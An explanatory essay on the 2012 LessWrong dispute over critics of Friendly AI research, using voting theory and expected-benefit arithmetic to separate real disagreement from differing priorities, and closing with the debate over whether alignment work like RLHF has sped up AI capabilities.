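# Real disagreement and differing priorities among AI-risk researchers

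## The question and the 2012 exchange that raised it

People who worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence recommend very different work. Some favour mathematical research on how to give a machine safe goals. Others would fund computer security, better laws, or ways to make people cleverer before such AI arrives. Two people can recommend different projects without either denying anything the other believes, although from outside the field this looks like disagreement. It often takes some digging to find out whether they contradict each other or have only ranked the projects differently.

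Users of LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, argued over that distinction in August 2012. Their argument concerned the critics of a research programme called Friendly AI.

### Friendly AI research in 2012

"Friendly AI" (FAI) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an advanced AI designed so that its goals are reliably good for humanity. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the programme dates from the following year, when *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture he thought would produce a benevolent machine. People writing in 2012 call the institute SI or SIAI; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University and agreed to change its own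 name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It set aside most of the proceeds for a "Friendly AI team".

The case for urgency was that people might have no second chance to correct highly capable AI systems that had the wrong goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the institute, argued that human-level AI could be built within the century and might lead fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. They called this an "intelligence explosion", and forum users often called it the Singularity.

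One plan is to write down what humans value as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and then build an AI that seeks high scores. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, acknowledged several ways this could fail. The programmers could get the function right but give the AI bad starting assumptions about the world. Even if they got both right, the AI's values could change for the worse when it revised its picture of what the world is made of. The best researchers alive might not be clever enough to carry out the plan. The idea might even be incoherent, since nobody has an example of an agent that stably steers the world by a fixed set of preferences.

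The institute had spent most of its effort on other things. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell asked the institute's staff to list everything they were doing. The first item in his notes (Karnofsky 2011) was a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the academic literature on subjects like diet. In 2012 the institute ran the Summit and prepared to spin off a separate organisation for teaching rationality. It also held a one-week workshop on one open problem in Friendly AI, with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) reports that the participants thought they had made enough progress for one to three papers, if they published it. In the same appeal, the institute counted more than 30 research papers of its own and promised that a much larger share of the money would go to research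 in 2013. Muehlhauser explained the slow start by saying that a proper Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and would need recruits who barely existed yet, so the institute had first looked for supporters.

### Why donors cared what the critics thought

MIRI was a long way from raising a few million dollars. In July 2012 MIRI (2012) offered to double every donation up to a total of $150,000, with matching money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and three other donors. It reached the target two days early, and MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced the resulting $300,000. The newsletter also carried an interview with Robin Powell, who had given $200 a month since August 2004 and sometimes had to rearrange his budget to keep it up. He said that donating was about "expected return" for him, and he thought Friendly AI was the right problem and that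 only MIRI was focused on it.

Economists and charity evaluators would judge a project by its expected benefit. This is the good each possible outcome would do, multiplied by the chance of that outcome and added up across all outcomes, with harm counted as negative. For example, a hypothetical project with a 1 in 100 chance of doing 1,000 units of good, and otherwise doing nothing, has an expected benefit of 10. Another with a 1 in 2 chance of doing 12 units has an expected benefit of 6. Someone who goes by expected benefit would fund the first, knowing that it will almost certainly fail.

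A big enough prize can make almost any chance look worth taking. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he met argued this way, saying the goal mattered so much that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. He rejected the argument and for some time thought it was his main disagreement with them. Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky and others at the institute did not argue this, because they did not think the chance was tiny.

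A donor also needs to compare the project with its alternatives, which are the other projects that could use the same money or effort. A ranking is one person's ordering of the alternatives from best to worst by expected benefit. The institute was willing to be judged this way. *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (Muehlhauser, 2012) offered donors a series of concrete proposals with a cost estimate for each. But a ranking depends on which projects it includes. Muehlhauser noted in the comments on his reply that GiveWell was comparing the institute with every possible use of a donation, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to discuss only the uses that reduce the risk of human extinction. The same person could rank the institute near the top of the projects that reduce extinction risk and much lower among all possible uses of a donation, without changing their view of any project.

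Muehlhauser argued that AI belonged at the top of the short list. Solving the problem of synthetic biology, for example, would only buy time until the next dangerous technology, but a Friendly AI could guard against all the others. One commenter objected that this possibility was little help to a donor, who needs to know whether building a Friendly AI has a good enough chance of working to beat the other ways of reducing those same risks. The commenter could not find an argument for that.

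GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, later cited this interest as one reason for several years of conversations with the institute. GiveWell (2010) published a short verdict that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors to do good, though its author planned to attend that year's Summit and encouraged interested readers to come. On 11 May 2012, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gave a longer account of objections to the institute's reasoning and management. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money into a fund for later use rather than give it to the institute, but he still called reducing such risks a "relatively high-potential cause".

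### Dai's list

By August, then, a LessWrong reader with money to give had heard plenty of reasons not to give it to the Singularity Institute. What to do with it instead was much less clear. Wei Dai, a regular on the forum who counted himself among the critics, raised the matter on 13 August. Dai (2012), in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, observed that the institute's plan to form a team and build a Friendly AI had many critics, but that "few of us seem to agree on what SIAI or we should do instead". He had collected seven suggestions:

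- work on computer security;
- improve laws and institutions;
- work on mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into software;
- work on intelligence amplification, which means making human beings smarter;
- build AI that does not act on its own, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions or a "tool" that works out options and shows them to a person;
- join the academic researchers who were already trying to build general AI, or trust them to know what they were doing;
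- stop worrying about the Singularity and get on with more mundane goals.

Most of the entries on the list are projects that somebody could fund, but the sixth is partly a project and partly a reason to leave the matter to others, and the last is advice to drop the subject. Dai did not say who had suggested each entry, except that intelligence amplification and uploading were his own ideas.

The word "cynical" in the title refers to Dai's explanation for these suggestions. He started from the premise that ideal reasoners would not disagree, and inferred that most of the suggestions probably came from some failing in the people who made them. He used himself, rather than the other critics, as the example. He tended to be too hopeful about a technology when he first met it and to grow more pessimistic as he learned the details, which left him most optimistic about whatever he understood least.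 This had happened with the cypherpunk movement, whose members hoped to change society with cryptography. He invented some of the key pieces, saw how the project would have to work in practice, and gave up on it. He thought uploading might look good to him only because he had not yet examined it closely enough.

He concluded that he could not trust any of the critics, including himself, and he did not think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better. In a follow-up comment, he wrote that people trying to work out how to face the Singularity were "so noisy as to be virtually useless". He asked whether anyone on LessWrong could think of a way to get something useful out of the noise.

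### "No, I do not think there is disagreement"

In the thread under Dai's *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, a user called private_messaging denied that there was anything to explain. The user began the argument with "No, I do not think there is disagreement", and then described a set of things that differ in size. In this example, someone tells many people that X is the largest member of the set, and they respond by naming larger members, though not all the same one.

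If somebody claims that 7 is the largest number in a list, one person can refute the claim by pointing to a 12 and another by pointing to a 20, without disagreeing with each other. If 7 was a particularly poor choice, private_messaging added, the list could contain an enormous number of larger numbers, and a crowd of objectors might hardly ever pick the same one. On this view, Dai had misread the seven suggestions by taking each as a candidate for the best thing anybody could do, which private_messaging thought uncharitable. In private_messaging's view, they were mostly "just examples of what is better to do than FAI".

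The comment was not popular. Its score stands at minus five.

A critic who says that Friendly AI research is not the best project needs only one alternative with a higher expected benefit. Calling the research worthless requires comparing it with doing nothing and finding no difference. Someone who rates computer security at 9, intelligence amplification at 6, Friendly AI at 2 and doing nothing at 0 will advise every donor against Friendly AI but still believe that the research does some good. A commenter called billswift took roughly this position lower down Dai's page. billswift thought that Friendly AI probably would not work, but that it was no bad thing that someone was trying, because the doubters could be wrong and the research might contribute to something else that did work. Karnofsky's post was severe, but he did not claim to have a tight case that the institute's work had low or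 negative value, and he said that the institute's arguments were too vague for anyone to make one.

Which reading is right affects how much weight the critics' shared rejection of the institute's approach deserves. If they were only naming different options that are better than Friendly AI, their separate opinions support the same conclusion, even though their suggestions vary. If they contradict one another about how the world works, some of them must be wrong about uploading, security or institutions, and a reader may fairly wonder whether they judged Friendly AI any better. Dai went further and lost trust in everyone in the argument. But he did not think the critics' disagreements vindicated the institute, and he said so when another user, gwern, used a small numerical model to argue that critics can be right that a plan is bad and still disagree about which plan is best.

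The distinction also affects what anyone could do about the split. Suppose one critic expects uploading to be possible within thirty years and another expects it to take three hundred. Brain-scanning experiments could, in principle, bring them closer together. But if the two have merely named different projects that they happen to know and like, there may be no factual dispute for an experiment to settle, and they could keep recommending different things forever without either being mistaken.

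Critics who value each other's projects and differ only about which comes first could pool their donations and support several. None of them would get exactly the split they wanted, but each would think the fund was doing good. This would not work if one contributor believed that another's favourite project made a catastrophe more likely. Dai considered such a fund in his follow-up comment and did not think it was safe, because people disagreed even about whether a given approach was better than doing nothing.

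That was a much stronger claim than the one in his post, and private_messaging said that anyone making it had to provide examples of critics who really disagree. For private_messaging, a real disagreement would be something like a promoter of intelligence amplification who regards computer security as "entirely unhelpful and a net increase in the risk". The commenter conceded that someone could reach that view through sufficiently twisted reasoning, perhaps by arguing that good security would annoy our future cyborg overlord.

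## What a different first choice shows

private_messaging's claim that the critics of 2012 did not disagree holds only if each of them was naming a project better than Friendly AI research, and not the best project available.

### Better than Friendly AI, or best

If one critic thinks security work is better than Friendly AI research and another thinks uploading is better than Friendly AI research, their views don't conflict, because one person could believe both.

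Now suppose each critic offers their project as the best one available. The critic who picks security must then think it better than uploading, since uploading is one of the alternatives, and the critic who picks uploading must think the opposite. This is a disagreement about order, because they rank the two projects oppositely by the same standard. At least one of them is wrong, even if neither has ever mentioned the other's project.

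This inference can fail in a few ways. If one critic judges projects by the risk of human extinction and the other by lives saved this decade, both could be right. A critic who has never heard of uploading has no opinion about it that could conflict with the other's. And if two projects would do equal good, two people can each truthfully say that no project is better than the one they chose.

private_messaging thought Dai uncharitable for reading the critics in this second way. The complaint is probably fair where a critic was only arguing with the institute and grabbed whichever counterexample came to mind. But a donor with $200 a month who asks where else to send it wants the best answer the critic has. Someone who thought uploading was the better project and said "security" anyway would be giving strange advice. Dai was asking for advice of this kind, so his reading is the natural one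 for any critic who was answering the same question. His list of seven suggestions does not record what each critic had been asked.

private_messaging had a better argument further down the thread of *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*. It would be incredibly difficult, the commenter wrote, to track how all the future technologies depend on one another and put them in order of arrival. But nobody needs the full order to see that Friendly AI comes late, because it relies on almost everything else. Building a provably Friendly AI would take methods for proving things about software, and anyone with those methods could much more easily prove that a program is free of ordinary security bugs. It would also take neurology, to specify what a human being is so precisely that a superintelligence could not settle on some weird interpretation. A critic who accepts all this can be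 confident that Friendly AI comes after security and brain research, and have no idea which of those two comes first.

The project that is furthest away isn't necessarily the worst use of a donation, so private_messaging's argument needs a further claim about the chance of success or the size of the benefit. Muehlhauser argued that Friendly AI could guard against all the other dangers, and a benefit that large might justify starting early on the hardest project.

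### Gwern's three critics

Gwern, unlike private_messaging, accepted that the critics might disagree about the best project, and defended them with a toy model. In the model, there are 10,000 possible research topics, and one of them is right. Three critics each list ten topics: the right one and nine wrong ones chosen at random. Each critic then picks a first choice at random from their own list.

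Each of the three critics endorses the right topic and nine wrong ones, so together they endorse at most 28 topics. Any given wrong topic has a 9 in 9,999 chance of being on a particular critic's list, so the chance that all three critics leave it off is (1 − 9/9,999)³, or about 99.7%. If the institute has picked a wrong topic, the critics will almost certainly all reject it.

The three critics will also almost certainly fail to agree on a replacement. The chance that all three pick the right topic is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.1%. The chance that exactly two pick it is 3 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 9/10, or 2.7%. They could also agree on a wrong topic, but this is too unlikely to change the rounded figures. So about 97% of the time they have three different first choices, even though each has narrowed 10,000 topics to ten without losing the right one. Gwern concluded that disagreement among critics proves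 little except that they are not perfect.

The arithmetic is correct, but the results would be almost the same if the critics knew nothing. Suppose three ignorant critics fill their lists of ten at random. They also reject any given topic about 99.7% of the time, and their first choices all differ more than 99.9% of the time. A donor who sees three critics reject Friendly AI and recommend three different things can hardly tell whether they are Gwern's critics or ignorant ones. The difference is that Gwern's critics never reject the right topic, while ignorant critics reject it as often as any other.

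The shared rejection counts against Friendly AI only to the extent that the critics would have recognised it if it had been the right project. In Gwern's model, they certainly would have. Suppose instead that each critic has only a 1 in 2 chance of listing the right topic, and that their mistakes are independent, so one critic's mistake makes another's no more likely. All three would then miss the right topic 1 time in 8. A donor who initially gave Friendly AI an even chance of being the right topic should lower that to about 1 in 9 after all three reject it. The rejection would still weaken the institute's case, but it wouldn't rule Friendly AI out.

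The critics' agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. If they have all read the same essays and share a blind spot, they might either all list the right topic or all miss it. They would then reject the right topic together half the time, so the donor's estimate that the topic is right should fall only to about 1 in 3, and the second and third critics would add almost nothing to the first.

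### Errors that do not cancel

Dai replied to gwern that nobody could safely average people's answers, because much of the noise probably came from shared systematic biases, which were unlikely to cancel out. He did not see how to subtract the biases either, since whoever tried would probably be heavily biased too.

Suppose people's estimates of a project's benefit are typically off by 6 units for reasons peculiar to each person, and everyone also overrates the project by the same 5 units. Averaging 100 people's estimates cuts the personal error to about 0.6, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The shared error stays at 5 no matter how many estimates are averaged.

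Dai tended to be most hopeful about whatever he had studied least. If most LessWrong users shared this habit, they would judge Friendly AI, presumably the project they had examined most thoroughly, more harshly than uploading. The result would be a unanimous rejection that looked exactly like the one skilled critics produce in gwern's model. Nobody in the thread showed that this had happened, but gwern's model can't rule it out because it assumes that no such bias exists.

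Gwern's two assumptions, that the critics have some skill and that their errors are independent, also underlie the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. The theorem concerns a group choosing between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, it requires that each voter be right more than half the time and that the voters' opinions be independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 64.8% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

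*Epistemic democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to groups that choose among many options by counting first choices, which is closer to what the critics were doing. Larger numbers would help gwern's critics too. With thirty critics instead of three, the right topic would collect at least two first choices about 82% of the time, and the chance that any wrong topic did so would be under 4%. Under gwern's model, we should expect three critics to choose different topics, but if thirty critics all chose different topics, that would be some evidence that they were less skilled than gwern supposed.

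Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' competence and independence are in fundamental tension. For example, people on a forum could become better judges of AI projects by reading the best available arguments, but because they read the same ones, a flaw in those arguments would mislead them all.

If the errors really were independent, there would be an easy way to get something useful out of the noise, as Dai had asked. Each critic could publish their whole list of ten. The right topic would appear on all three lists, and the chance that any wrong topic appeared on at least two is about 2.4%. Comparing the lists would therefore nearly always identify the right topic, even though the first choices had looked hopeless. Voting theorists call this approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes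 that a voter's ranking and the set of options the voter approves of are related, but that neither can be worked out from the other. A critic's single suggestion contains even less information than either. Shared biases would spoil the lists too, since all three critics could leave off the right topic for the same bad reason.

### Friendly AI last on every list

The critics in Gwern's model pick their favourites at random, so we can learn little from it about how real rankings might relate to one another. Suppose three critics have each ranked four projects by expected benefit, as follows.

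| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | Security | Uploading | Intelligence amplification | Friendly AI |
| Critic 2 | Uploading | Intelligence amplification | Security | Friendly AI |
| Critic 3 | Intelligence amplification | Security | Uploading | Friendly AI |

All three rank Friendly AI last, but each ranks a different option first. Both private_messaging and Dai would then be right, since the three do not disagree about Friendly AI but do disagree about what to do instead.

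Kendall's distance measures how far apart two such rankings are by counting the pairs of projects they place in opposite order. Four projects make six pairs. Critics 1 and 2 disagree about whether security ranks above uploading and whether it ranks above intelligence amplification. They agree on the other four pairs, so their distance is 2 out of a possible 6. Critic 3 is also at a distance of 2 from each of them.

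Three of the four pairs on which any two critics agree are comparisons with Friendly AI, which all the critics dislike. Without Friendly AI, three pairs remain, and any two critics disagree about two of them. Two random rankings would disagree about one and a half on average. Including Friendly AI therefore moves the critics' agreement from below chance to above it. Anyone who reports that AI-risk researchers agree on most comparisons should say which projects were on the list, since adding a few proposals that everybody considers hopeless raises the rate of agreement.

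Different first choices are a poor guide to this distance. If one critic ranks the projects in the order security, uploading, intelligence amplification, Friendly AI, and another swaps the first two, they have different favourites but disagree about only one pair. Two critics who both put security first could order the other three projects in opposite ways and so disagree about three pairs. With seven alternatives, two people with the same favourite could disagree about as many as 15 of the 21 pairs.

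### Why no replacement wins

The three critics might try to choose a replacement by majority vote. Security would beat uploading two to one, because Critics 1 and 3 prefer it. Uploading would beat intelligence amplification two to one, because Critics 1 and 2 prefer it. But intelligence amplification would beat security two to one, because Critics 2 and 3 prefer it. Each possible replacement would therefore lose to one of the others.

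Condorcet discovered this too, and both the paradox and the option that would avoid it are named after him. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one vote, and there is none here. A single person who preferred security to uploading, uploading to intelligence amplification, and intelligence amplification to security could not be said to support any project, and Condorcet thought a voting method should ignore such people. But a group can have circular preferences like these even when each member's ranking is consistent, as each critic's is here.

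Schwartz points out in *Cycles and Social Choice* that a cycle makes any choice unstable under majority rule, because whatever the group picks, some of the voters have the power to replace it with something they prefer. The three critics could adopt security, switch to intelligence amplification, then to uploading, and then back to security, with a majority in favour of every switch.

The order of the votes would decide the winner, because whichever project they hold back from the first vote wins. If they vote on security against uploading and then compare the winner with intelligence amplification, intelligence amplification wins. If they start with uploading against intelligence amplification, security wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four options in which a moderator uses the order of votes to get one option elected, although every voter prefers a particular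 rival to it. Friendly AI could not win this way, because it loses every comparison by three votes to nil. But if the institute agreed to change course only when a majority of its critics had the same first choice, it would continue with Friendly AI, which all three ranked last, because each replacement would get only one vote.

None of this follows from the different first choices alone. Suppose Critic 3 still puts intelligence amplification first but moves uploading above security. Uploading now beats security by two to one and still beats intelligence amplification by the same margin. That makes it a Condorcet winner, a replacement that a majority prefers to each of the others, even though the critics' first choices have not changed. If each of the three critics is equally likely to rank the three replacements in any order, and their favourites all differ, a Condorcet winner exists three-quarters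 of the time.

Counting first choices can also be badly misleading in larger groups. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 21 voters rank four options. Eight voters put option A first, more than choose any other option, but the other 13 put it last, so it loses to every rival one on one. Option C has only six first choices but beats each of the other three one on one. Someone who asked these voters only for their favourite would conclude that A was the most popular option.

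Cycles may also be fairly rare. With three critics and three replacements, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 1 in 18. The chance grows with the number of options, reaching 21.5% for seven voters and five options if every ranking is equally likely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, and Tsetlin and colleagues have argued that an even spread makes cycles most likely. The most comprehensive study of actual elections found that cycles typically did not occur, although researchers still dispute this because election records rarely show how voters would have compared every pair of candidates. Nobody collected full rankings from the critics of 2012 either, so it is impossible to know whether a majority of them would have backed any one replacement.

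### How much the cycle should worry a donor

If the three critics are ranking projects by expected benefit, there is a true order, and it cannot be circular, so at least one of the three majorities must be mistaken. Each critic has made three judgements about the replacements, and at least four of the nine are wrong whatever the true order is. For example, if Critic 1's ranking is correct, the other two critics have each made two mistakes.

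Four mistakes in nine is not much better than tossing a coin. Suppose the critics were equally unreliable, and independently so, when they compared Friendly AI with security. They would all favour security about 9% of the time if Friendly AI was really the better project, and about 17% of the time if security was. A donor who started with even odds should therefore move only to about 2 to 1 in favour of security after a unanimous verdict. This supports Dai's suspicion that people who cannot agree on the best project may not be worth trusting about the worst.

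But the critics may be much more reliable about Friendly AI than about the replacements. Even good judges will often misrank two projects of nearly equal value, but a project far behind the rest should be easy to spot. private_messaging used the argument about technologies that depend on one another to try to show that Friendly AI was that far behind. The rankings alone cannot settle the matter, because they leave out the size of the gaps. A critic who rates the four projects at 9.1, 9.0, 8.9 and 2 produces the same ranking as one who rates them at 9, 6, 3 and 2.9. The first is nearly indifferent between the replacements but sure that Friendly AI is worse, while the second strongly prefers one replacement and hardly distinguishes Friendly AI from the project just above it.

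## Whether a project helps, harms or merely helps less

In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, Wei Dai noted that people disagreed about whether any given approach had "positive, negative, or negligible expected utility (compared to doing nothing)", and therefore doubted that a shared fund was safe. If the critics had disagreed only about which project was best, they could have raised enough money for the top N approaches and expected to do some good.

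Two people disagree about the sign of a project's effect when one thinks it does good compared with nobody doing it and the other thinks it does harm. They disagree about the size of the effect when both think it helps, or both think it harms, but differ on how much. Someone who thinks the project makes no difference doesn't quite fit either definition. In practice, that person is closer to someone who thinks it helps a little than to an opponent, because the only reason either would have to want the work stopped is the resources it uses.

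Suppose three critics estimate how many percentage points each project would add to the chance of a good outcome, compared with nobody doing it.

| | Friendly AI | Security | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | +0.2 | +1 | +2 |
| Critic B | −0.5 | +1 | +2 |
| Critic C | +0.2 | +2 | +1 |

Critics A and B rank the projects identically, so a survey that collected only rankings would show perfect agreement (a Kendall distance of zero). But A is glad that Friendly AI research exists, while B thinks the world would be safer without it. If a millionaire offered to fund the research with money that would otherwise buy a yacht, A would accept the offer and B would prefer that the millionaire buy the yacht.

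Critics A and C have different favourites and disagree about the order of security and uploading, but neither objects to anything on the list. If the benefits add up, a fund that pays for all three projects is worth 3.2 points to each of them, and both could happily contribute to it.

The differences are larger in the second dispute. A and C are a full point apart on security and on uploading, while A and B are only 0.7 apart on Friendly AI. The smaller gap causes more trouble because A's and B's numbers are on opposite sides of zero, so they disagree about whether the project helps or harms.

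A ranking can also make a trivial difference look serious. If A gave security 1.9 and uploading 2, while C gave security 2 and uploading 1.9, they would still have different favourites. But each would lose only a tenth of a point by accepting the other's favourite.

If the list included "nobody does anything", A would rank Friendly AI above that option and B would rank it below, so the order would show that they disagree about whether Friendly AI helps or harms. It still wouldn't show when two critics were only a tenth of a point apart.

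### Paying for the top N

B values the fund for all three projects at 2.5 points, which is less than the 3 points B would expect from security and uploading alone but far more than nothing. B could therefore object to the Friendly AI project, contribute to the fund anyway, and still expect to do good. Disagreement over whether a project helps or harms isn't enough for Dai's conclusion, which also requires the harm to be large. If B put Friendly AI at −5, the fund would be worth −2 points, and B should not contribute.

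Harms of that size are plausible in this field, because a project that helps somebody build a dangerous machine could do much more damage than one that merely wastes resources. Xachariah, a commenter on Dai's post, had this worry about uploading. An uploaded person might be able to improve their own mind without limit, and Xachariah thought we already know that humans with enough power are unfriendly. Xachariah concluded that somebody had to work out what humanity really wants before any such project succeeded. Another commenter, torekp, pointed to the Amish, whose neighbours leave them in peace even though they could easily wipe them out. Gwern replied that the Amish pay taxes while refusing government services, and that recognisable minorities in many other countries have fared much worse.

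In Xachariah's view, uploading is dangerous if it arrives first but might be fine if it arrives later, so it can't be classed simply as helpful or harmful. Dai, who had himself suggested uploading, could have agreed and still wanted to fund it as long as it came later.

The three critics in the table could protect themselves by agreeing not to fund any project that one of them considers harmful. They would then fund security and uploading, and A and C would each give up only 0.2 of a point to keep B in the agreement. Larger groups would lose more under this rule, because a single pessimist can block a project and a large group will usually contain one. Without an agreement, A can fund Friendly AI research alone, so the most optimistic funder decides for everyone.

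### Harmful compared with what

billswift, who doubted that Friendly AI would work but was glad someone was trying, is the clearest case on Dai's page of a critic with no objection to the work being done. billswift did not even want the institute to branch out, since it might spread its resources over too many ideas. The request was for LessWrong to act as a clearinghouse for parallel ideas, such as intelligence amplification, that might prevent a bad outcome if Friendly AI never arrived.

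This position assumes that a failed attempt leaves everybody roughly where they started. If failure instead produced a powerful machine with slightly wrong goals, "it probably won't work" would be a good reason to stop the research. Two critics who both give Friendly AI a 5% chance of success can therefore disagree about whether the research helps or harms on balance, if they expect different results from failure.

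Suppose a donor can pay for only one project and asks Critic A about Friendly AI. A thinks the donation would add 0.2 of a point there, but 2 points if it went to uploading. Economists call the value of the best option forgone the opportunity cost. By A's estimates, counting that cost, donating to Friendly AI would leave the world 1.8 points worse off than it could have been.

A can truthfully say that the donation does good compared with nobody funding anything and does damage compared with funding uploading. If A shortens this to "Friendly AI research is harmful", A will sound like B. But B would still object if the money would otherwise have been spent on the yacht, and A would not. A disagreement about sign is only about how a project compares with nobody doing the work, so anyone who calls a project harmful should say which comparison they mean.

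Even if the millionaire's money would never have gone to uploading, A has a reason to object if the project hires three mathematicians who would otherwise have worked on uploading.

A researcher can also describe a real harm and still think a project does good overall. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people could misuse methods for controlling what AI systems say. But it rejects a halt to the research, arguing that badly aligned systems have already hurt people and could do far worse as they become more autonomous. Someone who counts only the objections in such a paper would wrongly conclude that it opposes the research.

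### Does alignment research do more harm than good?

Alignment research, the present-day counterpart of Friendly AI research, tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It can also make those systems more useful, and some people who worry about AI think this makes part of the research harmful on balance.

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or make things up. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers worried about misinformation may want to fix this, while those worried about an AI takeover may object because the fix makes the systems more competent. The two groups could agree about what the fix does to a model and still disagree about whether the world needs it.

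In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that this has already happened on a large scale. He concentrates on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers people prefer. Alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, developed the technique partly as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI then used it in InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and in ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the field.

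OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. Beth Barnes, another researcher, told Ngo that this comparison probably overstated the gain from alignment work, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on the raters' preferences. Ngo conceded in the comments that correcting for this could greatly reduce the figure. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. It is fairly clear that alignment researchers helped to build the product, but much less clear how much later it would have arrived without them.

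Speed is harmful if it leaves less time to make each generation of AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, AI spends less time at each level of capability, so researchers should expect to make less safety progress before it reaches the next one. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety work.

The LessWrong user Raemon made the strongest case for harm in the comments on *What just happened?*. Raemon argued that companies will have to fix the faults that customers and politicians can see. If safety researchers fix those faults early, companies can sell and improve their systems sooner. People get no more time after the fix to benefit from it, and they lose years before it when somebody could have worked on less visible problems that no company is paid to solve. Without a specific reason to think otherwise, Raemon expects commercially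 useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless".

Raemon was answering Sam Marks, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on supervising advanced systems. Marks had already made the best case for the other side in a reply to Ngo. He accepted that many of Ngo's examples had sped up AI, but thought this was more or less inevitable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and progress on the deeper problems would probably fix those too. He objected that Ngo had taken the benefits to be close to zero. Marks pointed out that today's systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and that they write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can monitor it. They are also useful for investigating their own misbehaviour, when they might have been nearly useless for it. Marks hopes to use each generation of AI to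 help make the next one safe, so he considers even small improvements in today's models quite valuable.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives some support to both Marks and Raemon. It reports its author's impression that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Marks can count the improvement as a benefit of alignment research, though Raemon can answer that the companies would have made most of it anyway, a few years later.

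Another commenter thought Raemon's argument proved less than Raemon claimed. A fault might be obvious enough for a company to fix but nowhere near obvious enough for the whole world to stop and wait for a proper fix. In that case, early work could still achieve something that later work wouldn't. The commenter accepted much of Raemon's reasoning, including that researchers have less influence on visible problems than they might think. On this view, the work still helps, but less than people hoped.

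### How the sum could come out either way

Defenders of speed used to argue that the speed-up itself was helpful rather than harmful. Christiano and others held that faster progress now would mean slower progress later, when AI is more dangerous, because companies would use up the easy gains early and have less hardware to add when they reached that stage. Ngo replies that early success also attracted the investment that is now building the hardware. Marks agrees that these arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect, though other commenters still defend them.

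If the speed-up is harmful, the project's overall effect depends on how that harm compares with the benefit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers a convenient way to compare them. It measures the danger by a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3%.

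Suppose that a safety project cuts this hazard by 20% but also makes more dangerous models arrive sooner. If that raises the remaining hazard by 10%, the risk for the year falls to 10.0%. If it raises the remaining hazard by 40%, the risk rises to 12.6%. An increase of 25% would exactly cancel the project's reduction.

Two researchers could agree on the 20% and on the arithmetic, and still disagree about whether the project should exist, only because one puts the harm from speed at 10% and the other at 40%. The first would conclude that the project helps overall, and the second that it does harm. Better measurements could in principle resolve the disagreement, but nobody has them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so even the 20% would be a guess.

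A project that advances safety more than it advances capabilities can still do harm. One of Ngo's commenters said that even a unit of each would be better than the status quo, and another answered that nobody knows what a unit is. Even if progress could be measured, timing would matter too. Suppose one part of the safety problem takes twenty years however many people work on it, because each step depends on the last, and dangerous AI is twenty-two years away. A project that finishes half of all the other work but brings dangerous AI three years closer leaves only nineteen years, which is too little time to finish the twenty-year part.

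The choice of comparison also causes confusion about Ngo's accusation that the alignment community tends to bring about the opposite of what it wants. One commenter took this to mean that things would have gone better if the community had never existed, and doubted that claim. Another agreed that it was implausible, at least when comparing how well aligned AI systems are at the same level of capability, but thought the community had plausibly done worse than if it had taken obvious alternatives, such as staying out of the companies racing to build advanced AI. This second claim is about forgone benefit, like Critic A's 1.8 points, and someone could accept it while believing that the community has done good overall.

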